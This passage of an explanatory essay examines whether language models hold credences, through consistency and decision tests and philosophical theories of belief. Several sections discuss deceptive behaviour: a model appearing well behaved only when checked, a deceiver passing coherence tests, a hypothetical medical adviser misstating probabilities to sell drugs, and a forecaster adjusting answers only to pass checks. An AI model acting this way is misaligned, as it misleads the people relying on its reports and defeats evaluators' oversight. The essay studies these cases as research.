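Keeping some checks out of training doesn't help if the model becomes consistent on everything while staying wrong, but it does show whether the model has learned more than the checks it trained on. The evidence on whether models learn more than this is mixed. Instructions for handling negation made GPT-4 worse at paraphrases, and ArbitrageForecaster had similar trouble. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports that models trained on examples of consistent reasoning generalized poorly to new cases, so the researchers rewarded consistency directly instead. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that further training on code and mathematics improved one kind of consistency but increased logical failures.

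Dragonevskiy's results were more encouraging. When a second model, Phi-3.5, was tested on a Russian phrase for negation that wasn't in its training, the bookmaker's median profit was 0.005, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the bookmaker. With the familiar phrase it was practically zero, so some of what the model had learned was specific to the wording. Dragonevskiy also found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was close to certain about most statements before training with the bookmaker. A model passes the negation check perfectly if it assigns probability 1 to a statement and 0 to its negation, even when the statement is false.

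Fluri and colleagues hoped that consistency checks might also expose lies, because they assumed it is easier to be consistent when telling the truth. But rewarding consistency could teach a model to keep its false answers consistent too. Pres, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to appear well behaved whenever it expects to be checked, but they think deception would be harder to sustain if the checks covered enough situations and compared the model's explanations with its actions. Africa and Mani found that consistency training tended to strengthen stable behaviours, and they expect deception to be one, though they didn't test deceptive models.

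## Testing whether one credence explains both reports and choices

A model that gives consistent probabilities might still make choices that don't fit them. If it has a credence in a proposition, that number should explain both the probability it states and its choice in every decision that depends on the proposition. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 30% chance of kidney disease should report 30%, order a test if missing a case would be four times as bad as testing a healthy patient, and turn down a bet on the disease at even odds. With enough such responses from a model, a researcher can check whether any single number fits them all.

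### A chooser who makes mistakes

Yamin and colleagues wanted their test, which assumes nothing about a model's values, to allow for an occasional slip as well. They defined a broad class of near-rational choosers, which economists call perturbed utility maximizers. Each of these agents has a credence and a set of values. It may choose partly at random, and it sets the probabilities of its choices to make

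(average expected value of its choices) − C(choice probabilities)

as large as possible. Without the penalty C, the agent would always pick the option with the highest expected value. One standard form of C penalizes predictability. The agent then picks the better of two options 73% of the time if that option is better by one unit, and 88% of the time if it is better by two. Another form penalizes departures from a default habit. Developers often train chatbots with a similar penalty for straying too far from an earlier version of the model.

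The model's values can depend only on what it does and whether the patient is ill. Without this restriction, values alone could explain any behaviour. For example, a model that treated everyone over 50 could either like treating people over 50 or believe that they are more often ill. Its choices would not distinguish the two, so Yamin and colleagues count such a preference as part of the model's beliefs.

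### Sufficiency and monotonicity

A near-rational chooser that reports its credence must meet two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the report to reflect any knowledge of the outcome that the agent uses in choosing. Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of infection, and 60 of them turn out to be infected. In separate conversations, it recommends treatment for 100 of these patients. Of those 100, 45 are infected, compared with 15 of the other 100, so the recommendations reflect information about infection that the reports leave out.

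The model's reports are perfectly calibrated, but a near-rational chooser with a credence of 0.3 for every patient couldn't have made these choices. It might have chosen at random which patients to treat, but each patient would have had the same chance of treatment, so infections would have been about equally common among treated and untreated patients. The model evidently had information that it used in its choices and left out of its reports.

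The size of the failure depends on how much the choices improve a prediction. An observer who predicted 0.3 for everyone would have a mean squared error of 0.21. Predicting 0.45 for the treated patients and 0.15 for the others would lower the error by about 11%, to 0.1875.

Monotonicity requires choices to move in a consistent direction as the report rises. In the earlier example, an antibiotic was worth 10 points to a patient with a bacterial infection and minus 2 to one with a viral infection, so at a credence of p its expected value is 12p − 2. Suppose an agent prescribes it with probability t at a credence of p, and with probability t′ at a higher credence of p′. If each probability was the best one for the agent at the time, then

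t(12p − 2) − C(t) ≥ t′(12p − 2) − C(t′)

t′(12p′ − 2) − C(t′) ≥ t(12p′ − 2) − C(t)

Adding the two lines cancels the penalties and leaves 12(p′ − p)(t′ − t) ≥ 0. Since p′ is higher than p, t′ can't be lower than t.

An agent that preferred to give antibiotics to people who didn't need them would have a negative number in place of the 12, and would prescribe less often as its credence rose. The test allows this because it assumes nothing about values. But no values can explain a prescribing rate that changes direction as credence rises. Suppose a model treats 20% of patients when it states a probability of 10%, 60% when it states 50%, and 40% when it states 90%. A preference for treating the ill can't explain the fall from 60% to 40%, and a preference for treating the healthy can't explain the rise from 20% to 60%.

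With more than two options, how often one option is chosen can rise and then fall as the stated probability rises. A doctor might refer more patients to a specialist as her credence that they are ill goes from 10% to 50%, and fewer as it goes from 50% to 90%. The general condition, called cyclic monotonicity, therefore applies to all the options together. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether a patient is ill, a model meets this condition if an observer can give each option a score for how much better it is when the patient is ill than when the patient is well, such that the average score of the model's choices never falls as its stated probability of illness rises.

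Yamin and colleagues proved that these two conditions are also jointly sufficient. If a model meets both, we can construct a near-rational agent that has the reported credences and produces the same data. Under monotonicity, there are some values and some penalty C for which the model's choice probabilities are optimal at every report. The agent chooses with those probabilities and ignores everything else about the patient. Under sufficiency, the model's choices contained no information about who was ill beyond what was in its reports, so the agent reproduces the whole pattern of reports, choices and outcomes. We would then need more data or an assumption about the model's values to reject the reports as its credences.

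Passing is sometimes weak evidence. An agent that states random numbers and decides by tossing a coin meets the sufficiency condition, because its coin tosses carry no information about who is ill. It also meets the monotonicity condition, because its choice probabilities are constant and so never fall. A stricter version requires the average score to rise whenever the choice probabilities change. In a real sample, the random agent's choices would rise and fall by chance, so it would probably fail.

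The tests also can't detect consistent exaggeration. A model that always reported four times the odds it acted on would pass both tests, because each report would still correspond to exactly one credence and higher reports would still mean higher credences. Yamin and colleagues accept that passing means only that the data haven't ruled the report out, and that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

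### Results on four medical tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, which they counted as separate models. The models had to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and colic in crying infants. Each task had 200 patients, and the researchers ran every prompt five times. In one prompt, they asked for a probability. In another, they asked whether the model could make a decision about the patient, and what it would decide if it had to. They classified these answers as a diagnosis of ill, a diagnosis of healthy, or a deferral.

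| Model | Reduction in prediction error from adding the model's choice | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

All 16 combinations of model and task failed a statistical test of sufficiency. Most of the failures were small, and the choice clearly improved predictions in only eight combinations. The largest improvement was about 30%, for Llama on diabetes. Rescaling the stated probabilities to match how often patients were ill didn't remove the failures, so poor calibration didn't cause them.

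Random variation in the reports may explain part of the result. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the stated probability had a standard deviation of about 0.10. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.2 for one patient and 0.4 for another, but sometimes reports 0.3 for both. Its choices in other conversations would help distinguish the two patients, so it would fail the sufficiency test even if every choice came from a steady credence for each patient. Rounding the reports would have the same effect. A failure therefore shows that a single report leaves out some of the model's information, but not that the model has no credence.

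Nine of the 16 combinations met the strict version of monotonicity. Another six were consistent with the weak version, and one, Llama on fever, violated it. No model clearly met the strict version on diabetes. For GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the diabetes decisions didn't improve predictions at all, but this would also happen if the model gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis.

The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities obeyed the law of total probability. The models were usually much less consistent than a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities for each task. A model's choices can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities violate this law.

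### Credences that change with the stakes

A person's credence in rain shouldn't depend on whether she stands to win £1 or £100 if it rains. Economists call this prize independence, and Savage's method of measuring credences relies on it. Yamin and colleagues tested it by telling the models that each probability would be scored by its squared error, which rewards an honest report. GPT-5's and DeepSeek's answers changed by no more than they normally varied between runs. Llama's answers typically changed by 0.22, more than twice their normal variation between runs.

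In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test on six small open models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They turned records from 20 datasets into short descriptions. One described a 27-year-old student who had passed none of nine courses. They first asked the model for the probability that the student would drop out. In a new conversation, they gave the costs of each mistake and asked for a probability and a decision together. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, the model should offer support whenever its probability of dropout is at least 100/1,100, or 9.1%. The researchers used five pairs of costs and described each decision in eight equivalent ways, including as insurance, a trade and a bet.

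When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they had just given. Variation between conversations can't explain this, because both answers were in the same response. Mentioning the stakes also moved the stated probabilities by 0.16 to 0.24 on average, after allowing for random variation. If the models had credences, the stakes affected how they reported them, or perhaps the credences themselves.

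Letting the models reason before answering reduced the contradictions to between 5% and 8% for three of the larger models, but most models' stated probabilities still changed when costs appeared. The researchers then trained each model to repeat its own original probability and choose the action that followed from it. This made the models much more coherent, including on subjects that weren't in the training data. However, when the researchers left a whole class of descriptions out of training, models that answered without reasoning still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions. These models had learned partly the general rule and partly how to handle particular kinds of payoff. The training didn't make the original probabilities more accurate, since it used them as its targets.

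### One latent belief behind sixteen responses

Smolin and Wilder treat the stated probability as one of many imperfect measurements of a credence. In September 2026 they tested whether a single hidden number, or latent belief, could predict a model's responses to 16 different prompts about the same question. Successful prediction would support attributing beliefs to the model under interpretationism, the view that to have a belief is to behave in ways the belief predicts.

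The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model used data from a US health survey to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce a higher average response.

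Three prompts asked how likely the proposition was: one asked for a number, one for a choice between ranges of probability, and one for a verbal label such as "somewhat likely". Another asked for a decision without giving any costs, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in four matched sets of three:

| Act if the probability is at least | Points gained on the bet if the proposition is true (1 lost if false) | Cost of a missed case relative to a false alarm |
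|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 2 | 2 times |
| 20% | 4 | 4 times |
| 10% | 9 | 9 times |
| 5% | 19 | 19 times |

The three decisions in each row should have the same answer. A bet that gains r points or loses one is worth p × r − (1 − p) on average, which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). The same threshold applies when a missed case is r times as bad as a false alarm.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that the latent belief determines how likely the model is to act in each decision. With z for the latent belief and t for the threshold, their formula is equivalent to

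odds of acting = (odds of z / odds of t)^b

where b measures how sharply the choice depends on the belief. With a threshold of 20% and b equal to 2, a model acts 75% of the time if its latent belief is 0.3, and 16% of the time if it is 0.1. With b equal to 10, it acts more than 99% of the time at 0.3. They assumed that stated probabilities vary around z, which puts the latent belief on the same scale as the model's reports.

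They estimated the thresholds and the values of b from one set of cases, then used them to predict responses in new cases. Suppose a model accepts a bet that gains nine points if a patient has kidney disease and loses one point otherwise, but declines to screen the same patient when the threshold for screening is 20%. Its latent belief is probably between 10% and 20%. An observer can predict that the model will state a probability of about 15% and accept a bet that gains 19 points if the patient has the disease and loses one otherwise.

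Smolin and Wilder predicted all 13 decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the likelihood answers from the decisions. They scored the predictions by how often they correctly ordered pairs of cases in which the model had responded differently to a prompt. Guessing would order half the pairs correctly. For the most capable of the nine models, the predictions ordered 80% to 95% of the pairs correctly and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in responses. The scores were much lower for weaker models and broadly rose with general ability.

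Adding a second hidden number for each case didn't noticeably improve the predictions, nor did allowing a more flexible relationship between the latent belief and the choices. This is evidence against the idea that decisions depend on another quantity that varies from case to case and isn't reflected in the reports. It doesn't rule out a constant reluctance to bet, because the formula could account for that with a higher threshold for the betting prompts.

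To deal with this, Smolin and Wilder used the thresholds stated in the prompts and fitted the formula to only two of the three kinds of decision. For example, they could fit it to the threshold and cost decisions, then predict the bets. The predictions remained highly accurate for the most capable models, even in a new domain. They became much worse for weaker models, because equivalent decisions had different effective thresholds. These models tended to be more cautious about bets, for example. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may have degrees of belief that guide their choices but aren't stored as probabilities. A model's responses would then rise and fall together, but it would convert the belief into an answer on a different scale for each kind of prompt.

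For the most capable models, the stated probability alone recovered over 90% of the improvement over guessing achieved by all the other responses combined. For example, if the other responses predicted the order of 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability predicted 87%, the stated probability would recover 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the improvement over the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who wants to predict such a model's decisions can therefore do nearly as well by asking only for its probability.

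Smolin and Wilder also tested sufficiency in Yamin and colleagues' sense. For capable models, decisions added little information about the truth beyond the latent belief. This was an easier test than the one in the medical study, because they calculated the latent belief from all 16 responses, including the decision they were testing.

### Why other experiments found a gap

These results seem to conflict with the Metaculus experiment, in which models often bet against their own forecasts. Part of the explanation is that the experiment used models from 2024 and 2025. Smolin and Wilder also found that weaker models were less predictable.

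The methods also differed. The Metaculus betting prompt required the model to bet and included a market price that the forecasting prompt left out. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the model could decline, and the bets contained no information about other people's opinions. Their scoring was also more lenient. Suppose the price is 0.45, but a model bets on Yes whenever its forecast is above 0.25. It then bets on the wrong side whenever its forecast is between 0.25 and 0.45. But its forecasts still fully determine its bets, so Smolin and Wilder's main analysis would assign it a threshold of 0.25 and predict its bets accurately.

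*Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the Metaculus paper, gives two possible explanations for its results. The methods may not have measured the belief that the models acted on, or the models may have had no fixed belief to measure. Pal and colleagues think both are probably true to some extent. The revised paper also describes an experiment in which models could use a search tool if they were unsure of an answer. The models were scored only on whether they searched less often when they were more confident. By this standard they were moderately consistent on average, although a few showed almost no relationship between confidence and searching.

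Differences in scoring and prompts don't explain every conflicting result. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* offered models one point for a correct answer, nothing for declining, and a penalty for a mistake. On a set of very hard questions, DeepSeek V3.2 stated an average confidence of 85%. At that confidence and a penalty of 10 points, the expected score for answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 10 = −0.65 points, so the model should decline. With penalties of 10 or more, its decisions matched the best choice given its stated confidence only 18% of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

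Smolin and Wilder also tested DeepSeek V3.2, so the choice of models can't fully explain the conflict. One important difference is that chatbots have a strong habit of answering questions, which doesn't affect a decision about screening a patient. Another is that answering under a penalty of 10 requires at least 91% confidence, whereas the highest threshold in Smolin and Wilder's prompts was 33.3%. Their experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether models refrain from acting when acting requires confidence that high.

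A number that explains both reports and choices might be something other than a credence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), Kumaran had models answer questions and rate their confidence. In a later prompt, each model saw its answer and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence usually predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence measures readiness to commit to an answer more than the probability of being correct.

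That pattern could arise from an ordinary credence. If a model withholds every answer with a stated confidence below 70%, its confidence will predict its decisions perfectly, however poorly it predicts the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that matched the model's token probabilities, which were better at picking out correct answers. The remainder still predicted the decisions but was almost unrelated to accuracy. This makes the readiness explanation more plausible, but a mistaken credence would produce a similar result. A model overconfident about medieval history would rate its answers on the subject highly and pass them on to users, but the extra confidence wouldn't make them more accurate. The result may also be specific to questions about a model's own answers. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, the model had not given an earlier answer.

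### Beliefs of a model and beliefs in a conversation

A model can reach different conclusions when it reasons about the same case twice, so it is unclear whether a credence belongs to the model or to one conversation. Smolin and Wilder tested this on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases per domain, they had each model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the proposition was, without asking for a number. They then continued from each piece five times to ask for a probability.

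Answers that followed the same reasoning were more alike than answers that followed different reasoning. Differences in reasoning typically accounted for about half of the variation in a model's answers about a case. This would happen, for example, if one piece of reasoning led to answers of 20% and 30%, and another to answers of 30% and 40%. The averages for the two pieces of reasoning, 25% and 35%, are each five points from the overall average of 30%, and each answer is five points from the average for its reasoning.

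A second experiment used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each one with all 16 prompts. Probabilities given after the same reasoning as a decision usually predicted it better than probabilities given after different reasoning about the same case, sometimes by a wide margin. But the latter still predicted decisions better than chance. The model's training and the facts of the case seem to produce a general tendency, which each conversation develops into a more specific belief. A model giving medical advice might therefore reach a credence of 0.3 in one conversation and 0.1 in another with the same case notes.

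Yamin and colleagues asked for reports and choices in separate conversations so that one answer couldn't influence the other. But if a model reasons its way to a different credence each time, a report from one conversation is only a rough guide to the choice in another. Asking for both in a single reply, as in the coding contract experiment, means the number can influence the choice. A good compromise is to have the model reason once, then ask for the report and the choice in separate continuations of that reasoning, so that neither answer can influence the other. Even then, if the reasoning contains a phrase such as "very unlikely", the model could repeat that judgment in both answers.

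## Whether coherent behaviour amounts to genuine belief

Suppose a model passes all the tests described so far. Its probabilities are coherent, a single number predicts both its reports and its decisions, and rewording the questions makes no difference. Philosophers disagree about whether it follows that this number is the model's credence, and most of their arguments were originally about people.

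### From choices to credences

The usual argument starts from a representation theorem like the one Ramsey sketched. If an agent's choices satisfy the theorem's conditions, she chooses as if she had coherent credences and a scale of values and always picked the option with the highest expected value. The argument concludes that she really has those credences and values. Observers can test whether her choices satisfy the conditions, but even if the choices pass, the theorem doesn't imply this conclusion. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can represent a cash machine as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and values of his enemy Moriarty while leaving his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident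 that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences, because the credences it assigns depend only on his preferences.

The argument therefore needs the extra premise that an agent really has the credences and values that uniquely fit its choices in this way. Meacham and Weisberg ask whether this is a claim about psychology or a definition. As a claim about people in general, it conflicts with the evidence. Many shoppers will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Psychologists have other theories that predict human choices better. A defender could limit the premise to agents whose choices satisfy the conditions, but nobody has studied such people, so there is no evidence about how their minds would work.

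If the premise is a definition, no evidence can refute it, but "credence" then just means whatever number makes the choices fit. We would need another reason to think this number has anything to do with confidence. The definition also means that no one who satisfies the conditions can choose badly by their own standards. Suppose a man wants above all to drink the whisky in front of him, but pours it down the sink. If his choices determine his values, he must have wanted to pour it away more than he wanted to drink it.

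Language models weaken one of these objections. A perfectly coherent person is hypothetical, but researchers can run a nearly coherent model thousands of times and examine its internal workings. They could therefore check whether the credences that fit its choices correspond to anything inside it.

### Other numbers that fit the same choices

The philosopher Lyle Zynda raised a further problem in 2000. According to the theorem, only one set of coherent credences fits the agent's choices, but incoherent credences can fit them too if the agent uses a different decision rule.

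Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain. A gamble worth 10 to her if it rains and 0 if it doesn't has an expected value of 6. We could instead say that her confidence is 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain, and that she weights each outcome by the square root of her confidence in it. The square root of 0.36 is 0.6, so she would still value the gamble at 6, and she would make the same choices as before in every other case. But her levels of confidence would add up to only 0.52. Meacham and Weisberg give a more extreme example that replaces each credence p with 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that 0, 0.5 and 0.9 become −1, 0 and 8.

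These descriptions might describe different minds, or the same mind in different units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that until we can tell which, it is unclear what it means to say that someone's credence is 0.6. Zynda's own solution was to treat as real only the features that all the descriptions share. On this view, it is a fact that the woman thinks rain is more likely than not, but it is not a fact that her credence in rain is 0.6.

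Meacham and Weisberg object that we also need facts about how much more likely someone considers one thing than another. Most people could decide at once whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 being 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien. They would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because those credences are closer together. Zynda's view also leaves no way to say that one person is more confident of something than another person is.

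Savage's urn can recover some of these facts. Suppose the woman considers rain as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 60 red balls out of 100. Every description gives the two events equal confidence, including the one that puts her confidence in both at 0.36. If a man considers rain as likely as drawing a red ball when only 30 of the 100 are red, he is less confident of rain than she is, as long as both of them think every ball has an equal chance of being drawn.

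A model's reports are another way to compare the descriptions, but they may not settle which is correct. Suppose a model bets as if its credences were 0.6 in rain and 0.4 in no rain, but reports confidence of 36% and 16%. It might have coherent credences and misreport them, or it might report its confidence correctly and take the square roots of those values when it bets. Smolin and Wilder use the model's reports to set the scale of latent belief, so their method would put its belief in rain at about 0.36.

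### Belief as successful prediction

Interpretationists think that being able to predict an agent's behaviour well enough settles whether it has beliefs. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, who applied the view to language models in 2025. On this definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions sufficiently well.

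An interpretationist has a good reply to the cash machine example. A human teller would go home at night, notice a customer's distress, and answer a question about the weather. The machine does none of these things, so the hypothesis that it is a teller predicts its behaviour badly. Holmes is a harder case. If everything he does after the blow fits his old credences, an interpretationist has to say that he never acquired Moriarty's. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this reply and say it relies on the kind of extra assumption about belief and preference that they wanted to expose, so the interpretationist still has to defend the definition.

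One argument for applying interpretationism to language models is that it could explain some of what they write. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the idea that models only pass on what people have written, as a library does, so their sentences could get their meaning from human text. But models sometimes use a new name for a new thing, and it is hard to see how that name could get its meaning from text in which it never appeared. If the model had beliefs, desires and intentions, the name could get its meaning from them, as it would if a librarian had made it up. Lederman and Mahowald emphasize that interpretationism allows even very simple creatures to have such attitudes, without requiring consciousness or intelligence.

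The definition does not specify how good the predictions have to be. Smolin and Wilder's predictions were very good for the strongest models and much worse for weaker ones, with no obvious point at which belief would begin. The hypothesis should also predict better than its rivals, but the more complicated formulas that Smolin and Wilder tried still included something like a belief, so their comparison provides little evidence about explanations that include nothing of the kind.

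Some researchers prefer to say only that models behave as if they had beliefs. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, the blogger Jessica imagines a speaker whose audience objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation" and other terms before settling for "states", and the audience objects to that too. One reader compares such research to the economist John Rust's 1987 study of Harold Zurcher, who decided when to replace the engines in a fleet of buses. Economists can look for a model that fits Zurcher's decisions without asking him what he was thinking. Such a model is enough to predict when he will replace an engine, but it wouldn't support an accusation of deception.

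### An internal state that does the work

Realists think a credence is an internal state that helps cause an agent's behaviour, so two systems could behave identically even though only one had beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, consider both internal representations and dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several philosophical theories of representation. On one kind of theory, a state represents rain partly because it carries information about rain. On another, the relations between internal states must mirror relations between things in the world.

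Researchers often look for internal states that might be beliefs by using a probe, a small separate program that reads some of the numbers inside a model, to estimate whether the model takes a sentence to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to using a brain scan to tell whether someone believes a claim. They propose four requirements that an internal representation should meet to count as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

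- **Accuracy:** the representation should usually be right about questions on which we expect the model to have true beliefs, such as the capital of France. Otherwise, it can't help explain why the model performs so well.
- **Coherence:** it should roughly obey the laws of logic and probability, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change it. It should also cover combinations of sentences, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
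- **Uniformity:** it should work in the same way across subjects, so that a probe developed on sentences about cities also works on sentences about plants.
- **Use:** the model should rely on it when deciding what to write. Suppose researchers alter the representation of "umbrellas keep people dry" so that it counts as false. If the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, that is evidence of use.

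Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects truth, because other properties can coincide with truth in a set of test sentences. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell built probes that were right more than 80% of the time on a set of common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so the probes must have been detecting something other than truth.

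Coherence alone is not enough to establish belief, because a representation of what is true in a story can also be coherent. In a complete fictional world where Paris is the capital of Italy, every statement is either true or false, and none is true together with its negation. A model that writes fiction may need to keep track of such a world without believing the story. Herrmann and Levinstein make this criticism of a method that Burns and colleagues published in 2022, which found candidate beliefs mainly by searching for coherence. Rewording the sentences with negations changed the method's results.

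There is already weak evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found in 2023 that the internal pattern distinguishing true from false could differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. Use is difficult to test because nobody fully understands how a model produces its answers. True beliefs would help a model both to tell the truth and to deceive, so researchers need some idea of what the model is trying to do before they can say how a belief should affect its answers. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* similarly argues that evidence from inside a model can't identify its beliefs without evidence about its behaviour.

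### Meaning, existence and evidence

Keeling and Street separate three questions about credences in language models: what researchers mean when they attribute them, whether they exist, and whether current methods can measure them. Answering one doesn't necessarily settle the others. Researchers could sincerely attribute credences to models that have none, just as eighteenth-century chemists sincerely claimed that burning objects released phlogiston, a substance that does not exist.

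Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute degrees of belief to language models usually mean this literally. Several groups say that a model that imitates a well-calibrated person isn't enough, because they want models to be honest about their own confidence. Such a model would be enough if researchers only wanted useful probabilities.

Keeling and Street conclude that models plausibly have credences but that the evidence is inconclusive. Some models can find their way around a simulated environment using text commands and then describe its layout. Credences about the layout would explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language. Probes can often tell true sentences from false ones using a model's internal states, but these states might not be beliefs. They could be desires, for example, which would also carry information about truth if the model happened to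 want true things to be true.

Keeling and Street are more doubtful about measurement. One common method is to ask a question 100 times and treat the share of identical answers as the model's confidence. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 40 of 100 runs, its confidence would be about 40%. However, a user can distort this share by changing the temperature setting or by limiting sampling to the most probable tokens. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution to avoid the second problem, but they still see no clear reason why the share of answers should match a credence.

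Smolin and Wilder's results make it more plausible that something like a credence guides the strongest models. Keeling and Street, however, take a credence to be a mental state that helps cause behaviour. The results don't settle whether models have such states, because a number can predict behaviour without describing one.

Hofweber and colleagues start from the idea that beliefs are supposed to be true. If someone falsely believes that she is the head chef of a French restaurant, something is wrong with her belief, but nothing is wrong if she only imagines it. A model trained solely to continue text has internal states whose purpose is to predict the next token, so nothing is wrong with those states if they represent the world inaccurately but predict the text better that way. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs and is under no obligation to be coherent,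 which makes it arational, like a toaster, rather than irrational.

Later training can change this. If developers reward a model for truthful answers, its internal states can acquire the purpose of being true. The model can then have beliefs, which ought to be coherent. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters may reward what they think is true instead of what is true. It is also hard to tell whether a particular inconsistency is a failure of rationality, because the model may just be reproducing inconsistencies in its training text.

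On this view, whether a model has beliefs depends partly on its history. Suppose two developers happened to produce identical models, one by training for truthfulness and the other by training only to predict text. Hofweber and colleagues' argument suggests that the first might have beliefs and the second might not. An interpretationist would say both have the same beliefs, since they would behave identically. The difference in their histories doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict what the models will do.

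### Four hard cases

A model playing a character can be coherent without believing what it says. Suppose a user asks a model to play an astronomer from the year 1500. The model gives a 95% probability that the Sun goes round the Earth, bets accordingly, and answers related questions consistently. During the game, we can predict its behaviour well by assuming that it believes this. But that assumption no longer predicts its answers if the user ends the game and asks for help with physics homework. An interpretationist who considers both parts of the conversation would say the model believed that the astronomer would give those answers, and wanted to stay in character.

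An interpretationist could also attribute the false belief to the character. Smolin and Wilder mention three things that might hold a belief: the underlying model, an instance of it in one conversation, and the model while it plays a particular persona. A realist would check whether the model still represented "the Earth goes round the Sun" as true during the game, and whether it used that representation to choose the astronomer's mistakes. Applying Hofweber and colleagues' formula, which compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" answers, would wrongly attribute the astronomer's opinion to the model.

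The same problem arises if a model always imitates a well-calibrated person. An interpretationist would see no difference between a perfect, permanent imitation and having that person's beliefs. A realist would distinguish a model that relies on its own estimate of what is true from one that relies on an estimate of what such a person would say.

A consistent deceiver can make all its statements fit a credence it doesn't have. Suppose a medical adviser has a credence of 0.1 that an infection is bacterial but wants to sell antibiotics. It tells the patient that the probability is 90%, recommends the drug, and says 10% when asked how likely the infection is to be viral. Everything the patient sees fits an honest adviser with a credence of 0.9. But if the pharmacy privately asks which drugs such patients will need, the adviser might answer from its credence of 0.1, and an interpretationist could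 use that answer to identify the deception. If the adviser would behave like an honest one in every possible situation, an interpretationist would have no grounds for calling it a deceiver.

A realist could call a language model a deceiver if it told a patient that an infection was 90% likely to be bacterial while an internal credence of 0.1 guided its choice of what to say. Researchers might be able to test this by altering that internal state to make a bacterial infection seem more likely. An honest adviser that had started at 10% would then state a higher probability, whereas the deceiver would keep telling the patient 90% but change its private advice to the pharmacy. Hofweber and colleagues' coherence norms concern the adviser's beliefs, which could be perfectly coherent while it lied.

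In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a kind of machine that works as a giant lookup table, with a prewritten reply to every possible conversation. Nobody could build one, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But if such a table held the replies of a highly coherent model, it would pass every behavioural test that the model passed.

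An interpretationist who relies only on predictions has to accept that the lookup table has beliefs. A realist can deny it, because nothing in the table represents rain and influences all its answers about rain. Each reply is a separate entry, so changing the table's forecast for tomorrow would not change its bets on tomorrow's weather. The table therefore fails Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement of use. Hofweber and colleagues make a similar point about a dictionary, which contains information that readers can learn from but doesn't know anything. In practice, a model may similarly have memorized the answers to a published test. Asking new questions can expose this, since any table small enough to exist would soon run out of entries.

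The last case is a forecaster that makes its probabilities consistent before answering. Suppose it first estimates 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its negation, then adjusts them to 0.45 and 0.55. People also revise their opinions when they notice an inconsistency, so the adjustment doesn't show that the final numbers aren't credences. An interpretationist would check which numbers best predict the system's other behaviour. For example, if it should act only when the event is at least 48% likely, it would act with a credence of 0.5 but not with one of 0.45. A realist would ask which number the system uses to make that decision.

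Hofweber and colleagues' view suggests that the purpose of the repair matters. A forecaster that revises its estimates to get closer to the truth is doing what coherence norms require, while one that revises them only to pass a consistency check does not have that aim. The result may also depend on which questions the forecaster considers together. If it averages its original estimate of 0.5 with its estimate of 0.7 for a paraphrase, it will report 0.6 instead of 0.45. Both sets of answers would be coherent, but neither number would be a stable credence in the event.

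### What behaviour can rule out

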